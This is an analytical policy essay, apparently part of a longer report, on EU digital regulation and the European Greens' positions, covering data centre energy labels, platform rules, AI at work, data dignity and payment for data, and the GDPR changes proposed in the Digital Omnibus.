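On energy, the EU has gone further in regulating data centres than the AI models that run in them. Under the 2023 directive, data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts must report on their energy performance. The European Commission published an analysis of the first year's data in July 2025 and maintains a public dashboard of aggregated figures. A second report, published in October, found that only 8% of EU data centres recovered their waste heat, according to Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026).

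On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that will label individual data centres, subject to two months' scrutiny by Parliament and the Council. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027. The energy grade, from A to G, depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.5, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling and other overheads. The March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), required a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A and gave a G to anything above 1.9.

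PUE does not measure how efficiently the computers themselves work, a criticism that Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) made of the draft. A well-cooled data centre could get an A while running inefficient models on inefficient servers, so the label will not fill the gap that the AI Act left.

Technology companies think the scheme is unfair for other reasons. Their trade association, CCIA Europe, complained that it applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). The association also said that operators who save water to improve their rating may have to use more electricity for cooling, and warned that investment could leave the EU. The trade-off between water and energy is real, but the objection about differing climates is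 weaker if customers use the labels as the Commission intends, to compare data centres in the same region.

Binding limits are further off. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, and its public consultation runs until 14 December 2026. The supporting study began in early 2026 and is due to last 24 months, so the proposal should come out before the study ends. Even so, the proposal will come four years after the reporting law. The main drawback of measuring first is that consumption keeps growing in the meantime.

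The European Greens have become more specific about the problem since the manifesto. In a December 2025 resolution, they said that energy and water use "should be transparently monitored" and that the EU should consider further rules to save both. They also favoured smaller models built for particular tasks. The Federation of Young European Greens, the party's youth wing, had asked for "strict regulation" in *AM-50-2 to R4*, but the adopted text was softer. Monitoring appears only in the resolution's discussion of risks, not among its fifteen numbered demands.

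Green MEPs are now concentrating on the minimum standards. *Tell Europe* (2026), a Greens/EFA campaign backed by 18 of them, including Cormand, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, gives citizens a tool with suggested responses to the consultation. It demands that data centres should not drive up energy prices, take water from families and farmers, or threaten nature. These demands go beyond measurement and are easier to campaign on than carbon reports. But they concern the local effects of data centres, and the campaign page does not ask AI developers to disclose what their models consume.

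## Big Tech's power, personal data and digital rights

In the manifesto's economic chapter, the Greens call for a "rights-based, decentralized approach to digitalization" in place of Chinese state control and American "surveillance capitalism". Under surveillance capitalism, companies offer free services and earn money from the data they collect about users. The party doesn't define "decentralized", but the word suggests many smaller services that work together instead of a few very large ones.

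The French Greens (Europe Ecologie - Les Verts) proposed in *AM-643-1 to S 5.2* that digital technology should first protect individual rights and only then create value for companies. The adopted wording similarly places rights and the common good "before the interests of private corporations". The Greens therefore accept commercial digital services, provided rights come first.

### How the instruments would work

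Interoperability means that competing services can exchange data, as email providers do when their users write to each other. Most large social networks don't allow this, so anyone who leaves one loses touch with the people who stay, and a better rival struggles to attract its first users. Requiring large networks to connect with rivals would weaken their advantage without changing who owns them. But the only policy the Greens name here is the European Interoperability Framework, which is guidance for public administrations and places no duties on social networks.

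Technical standards determine how systems connect, and large companies can afford to send engineers to the committees that write them. The European Green Party wants to open this work to independent developers, civil society and small firms, and to pay them for taking part, though it does not say who would provide the money. The proposal is one of the manifesto's more practical ideas, because the EU relies on standards to fill in the details of laws such as the AI Act.

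The proposed European Data Space would open anonymised data for purposes such as medical research and climate policy. For example, hospitals could contribute patient records with the names removed, and researchers could look for a drug's side effects across several countries. Anonymising patient records is hard because a date of birth, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. The Greens do not specify whether companies could use the data.

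On platforms, the party mainly wants the EU to enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on illegal content and transparency. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, for example to elections or children, and allows the Commission to fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Greens also say platforms must protect legal content, which would discourage them from deleting posts just because they might be illegal.

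The manifesto gives no details of its "right not to be tracked". Websites in the EU generally need consent before they place tracking cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a browser, so people face a banner on almost every site. A real right would presumably make refusal the default or let people refuse once for all sites.

The party also wants EU law to protect people from the abuse of spyware, software that secretly reads the contents of a phone. It does not call for a total ban, but wants to prevent governments from citing national security to escape accountability. That would be difficult because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

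In the economic chapter, the Greens promise small firms a level playing field and want multinationals to pay more tax, but they do not ask for technology companies to be broken up. In the rights chapter, they call for an EU framework against concentration, but only for the media.

### Too much regulation or too little

Industry groups and much of the centre-right think that Europe's digital rules already hold back its companies. Compliance has fixed costs that burden a start-up far more than Google, so strict rules can protect the largest companies from competition. The Commission's Digital Omnibus responds to this concern. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings at €5 billion by 2029, or about 0.03% of one year's EU economic output. This figure doesn't include the products that companies never launched because of the rules, which are harder to measure.

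Berjon, a critic of the Omnibus, accepts in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that European regulation has become too complex. But he argues that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable, so good regulation helps them compete. The Greens take a similar view in their manifesto, promising to avoid rules more burdensome than the public good requires.

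Advocates of break-ups, by contrast, argue that rules on conduct leave the motive to cheat in place. If a company runs an online marketplace and also sells goods there, the law can forbid it from ranking its own goods first. But the company would still profit from doing so, and regulators have to keep checking an algorithm that its owner understands better than they do. Splitting the company removes the motive, but break-ups can take years in court, and one of the successors may become dominant again if users still want to be where everyone else is.

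EU law already allows a middle course. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for the largest platforms, the Commission can impose structural remedies on a company that systematically breaks the rules. The Greens could have asked the Commission to use this power, but the manifesto's digital passages don't name the Act. Their best answer to monopoly is interoperability, which would make it easier to leave a platform, but the manifesto gives too little detail to make it a convincing substitute for a break-up.

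### AI at work

The manifesto's firmest workplace demand is in its social chapter, *building a europe of social rights*, where the European Greens promise not to let employers monitor workers with AI-based surveillance tools. The promise has no exceptions, so the ban could also cover a camera that stops a machine when someone's hand gets too close.

The AI passage adds that workers should always be able to disconnect from AI systems. This differs from the "Right to Disconnect" in the social chapter, which usually means a right to ignore work messages outside working hours. It is also harder to apply, because while a translator can work without AI software, a warehouse worker cannot easily opt out of a system that assigns everyone's tasks. Groen's *AM-366-2 to S 5.3*, the Flemish amendment on human control at work, might have helped the warehouse worker more than the general principle delegates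 adopted, because the worker could have appealed to a person.

Parliament has asked for supervision of these systems, which is less than the manifesto's ban. The European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management* reports that the employment committee said no algorithm alone should decide to hire or fire someone, and workers should know what data their employer collects. The committee also saw opportunities to use these systems to organise work better. The full European Parliament (2025) later adopted a text on the subject, but only the Commission can propose a law. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work already restricts automated monitoring of people such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

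### Copyright and data dignity

The Greens want "proper" enforcement of copyright law for AI models so that it fully protects creators. But enforcement alone might not get creators paid. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. A developer can therefore follow the rules without paying authors who haven't opted out.

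The idea of "data dignity" comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who argued in a 2013 book that online services should pay people for their data. He and the economist Glen Weyl developed it with three colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), which argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that they can collect and keep, when they should treat it as work and pay for it. According to *Community by Design* (2025), data dignity came to mean fair pay, recognition and decent conditions for this work.

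Lanier applied the idea to generative AI in "There Is No AI", a 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he sees a large model as a collaboration among the people whose data went into it. Software would calculate which contributions most influenced a given result.

Europe Ecologie - Les Verts, the French Greens, brought this into the manifesto with their amendment *AM-363-3 to S 5.3*. Two of its sentences match word for word a passage from Lanier's essay that the broadcasting industry website NAB Amplify quotes. They describe a world that connects digital material with the people "who want to be known for having made it". In some versions, those people could also be paid after a model recombines their work. The amendment does not mention Lanier, although it proposes giving people credit for what they make.

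The adopted text leaves out the borrowed sentences and a plan to agree on a definition with other countries. It adds a stronger principle that commercial AI developers may not harvest people's data "for free" and that the data belongs first to the people who created it. Lanier presented payment as one possible version, but the Greens rule out free use. Their principle also covers all data "generated by human actions", which could include clicks and location records as well as books and pictures. They do not explain how anyone would get paid.

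### What one person's data is worth

Paying people for their data is hard because one person's contribution usually makes little difference to a model. If ten websites contain the same fact, deleting one would barely change the model, so each site seems worthless, but deleting all ten would remove the fact from the model.

A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages how much a contribution adds to every possible combination of the others. An exact calculation would require training a model on each combination, which means 1,024 (2¹⁰) models for ten contributors and more than a billion for 30. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) describes valuing every sample in a large dataset as generally computationally intractable. Estimates that take less computation exist, but *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes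 that they need more work.

Even a perfect measure of data's value would not give a good price for it. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that sellers have a reason to misreport their costs when buyers use common valuation methods to set payments.

The payments could also be tiny. If AI companies shared 10% of €10 billion in revenue equally among the EU's roughly 450 million people, each would get about €2.20 a year.

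Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues expected data to hold its value better than this suggests, because models can take on harder tasks when they have more of it. This is a good argument that everyone's data together is valuable, but it does not show that one ordinary person's share is large. They also acknowledged that users do not create data alone, since companies have to record and organise it.

Their more promising proposal was a "data labor union" that would bargain with companies and could call a strike. *Data Leverage* (2020) discusses the same tactic of withholding data to make companies change their practices. A strike would affect only new data, though, because developers would keep what they had already copied. The union would also need a legal right to stop developers from collecting its members' public posts.

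Payment is more realistic for creative work, where a model may depend heavily on one person's distinctive style and collective bodies already license rights. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), all participants wanted payment if developers trained AI on their work. Not all wanted credit, and some feared being associated with the model's output. Data dignity could therefore work as collective payment for creators, but it looks much less practical as a wage for everyone.

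### From individual rights to European control

The European Greens moved in this direction in *European Digital Democracy*, a resolution they adopted in Lisbon on 7 December 2025. It calls for fair pay for artists, "for example through licensing or levy models", and does not mention data dignity. A licence would let creators or their representatives charge for permission, while a levy would collect money from AI companies and distribute it. Both can work without calculating the value of each work, but they would not pay ordinary users for their data.

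| Subject | Manifesto, February 2024 | Resolution, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Surveillance by companies and states | Dependence on foreign technology companies |
| Interoperability | General aim | Strong regulation of social networks |
| Tracking | Right not to be tracked | No behavioural profiling of minors; highly personalised recommendations off by default |
| Public money | Pay for taking part in standard-setting | Procurement and AI investment for open European technology |
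| Private communications | Protection from spyware abuse | Right to end-to-end encryption; no "chat control" (scanning of private messages) |
| AI monitoring of workers | Ban | No demand |
| Payment for data | Data dignity for everyone | Licensing or levies for authors |

The language on market power is also stronger. The party writes that "we must break Big Tech's monopolies in the social media infrastructure". The resolution relies on interoperability, public procurement and stricter regulation, and still does not demand that companies be broken up. It also calls for fines too high for companies to treat as a business risk. Two days earlier, the Commission had issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading verification badges and transparency failures.

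The party's evidence of dependence is weaker than it looks, because its resolution uses a 90% figure for three different claims. The party first says that non-EU companies control the servers that store over 90% of European data. It later says that 90% is "processed abroad", and in the background notes it says that 90% is stored outside the EU. An American company can store European data in Frankfurt, so foreign control of the servers doesn't mean that the data is abroad.

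The Greens/EFA group took up the same theme in June 2026, shortly before the Commission was due to present a package on technological sovereignty. *Greens/EFA Group in European Parliament joins forces with businesses and NGOs*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the group issued a joint statement with six civil society organisations and more than a dozen European technology companies, including OVHcloud, Proton, Mastodon and Nextcloud. The signatories asked public bodies to buy more European technology, which would benefit the companies that signed.

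The signatories wanted the EU to judge suppliers by "genuine operational control" and by their legal independence from "non-democratic jurisdictions". Read literally, the second criterion would not exclude American suppliers, so whether they qualified would depend largely on the first. The statement also favours technology that protects privacy and saves energy.

The Greens have therefore shifted their emphasis towards European control of infrastructure, especially in how they describe the problem and where they want public money to go. Most of the resolution's fifteen demands still concern users, creators or platform rules, and some are more precise than the manifesto. But European control can conflict with individual rights, because a European company can track people as closely as an American one, so public buyers would have to insist on privacy as well as European ownership.

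### The Digital Fairness Act

The Greens' manifesto called for a Digital Fairness Act to protect people from intrusive online advertising. The Commission proposed a law with that name on 11 November 2026. The proposal is much broader, covering manipulative website design, influencers, video games and personalised prices, and would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices.

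The proposed Digital Fairness Act does less on advertising than the manifesto suggests. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), businesses could not use profiling to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also could not use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, to target anyone. Online platforms already face similar bans under the DSA, so the main change is extending them to other businesses. Companies could still profile adults from their shopping or browsing history. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a wider ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the Act's advertising article omits it.

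The proposal comes closer to what the party asked for in 2025, when its Lisbon resolution called for a ban on addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), that term now appears for the first time in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The Commission could also investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

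Germany's technology industry association, Bitkom (2026), criticised the proposal as extra bureaucracy and wanted the EU to enforce existing laws more consistently. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed several of the measures but argued that they leave too much responsibility with users. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

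### Personal data in the Digital Omnibus

The Greens are defending the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it in the data-protection part of the Digital Omnibus, and the Lisbon resolution called for the whole package to be rejected. On 21 October 2026 member states agreed on their position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they would let companies train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. This is close to the opposite of data dignity, because companies could take the data for free by default.

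But the Omnibus also contained a proposal that resembled the manifesto's right not to be tracked. It would have let people set their choice once, for example in their browser, and required websites to respect it. Civil society groups welcomed this proposal even though they opposed much of the package. The Council rejected the proposal after countries including Germany and France warned of damage to the European economy. The European Greens had called for the whole Omnibus to be rejected, including this measure, which was one of the few that would have advanced their own demand.

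Green MEPs have been more selective and have tabled amendments. The privacy organisation noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments from all groups in October 2026. In the *Data Privacy Ranking*, published on noyb's GDPR-OMNIBUS website, Greens/EFA had the highest score, +17, ahead of the Socialists and the Left on +12 each. The score appears to be the number of amendments noyb thought would strengthen privacy minus the number it thought would weaken it, which for Greens/EFA is 25 minus 8. The *Ranking* found that the centre-right EPP had done most to weaken privacy. Liberal MEPs took five of the top ten places for pushing back against the Commission's proposals. noyb campaigns against the Omnibus, so its scores partly measure how far MEPs agree with noyb.

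A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), concludes that the changes would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to find out what data the company holds about them and defend their rights at work.

National Green parties have also tried to influence the Council. In September 2026 the Austrian Grüne (2026) urged their government to vote against the Omnibus, saying that people's data was not a store of raw materials for Meta, Google and OpenAI. Austria voted against the Council's position in October, as did Germany and Estonia. These governments' reasons may have differed from the Greens'. Germany wanted an impact assessment and more freedom for websites to ask again after someone refuses tracking. Trilogue negotiations can begin once Parliament agrees on its own position, which it expects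 to do in February 2027.
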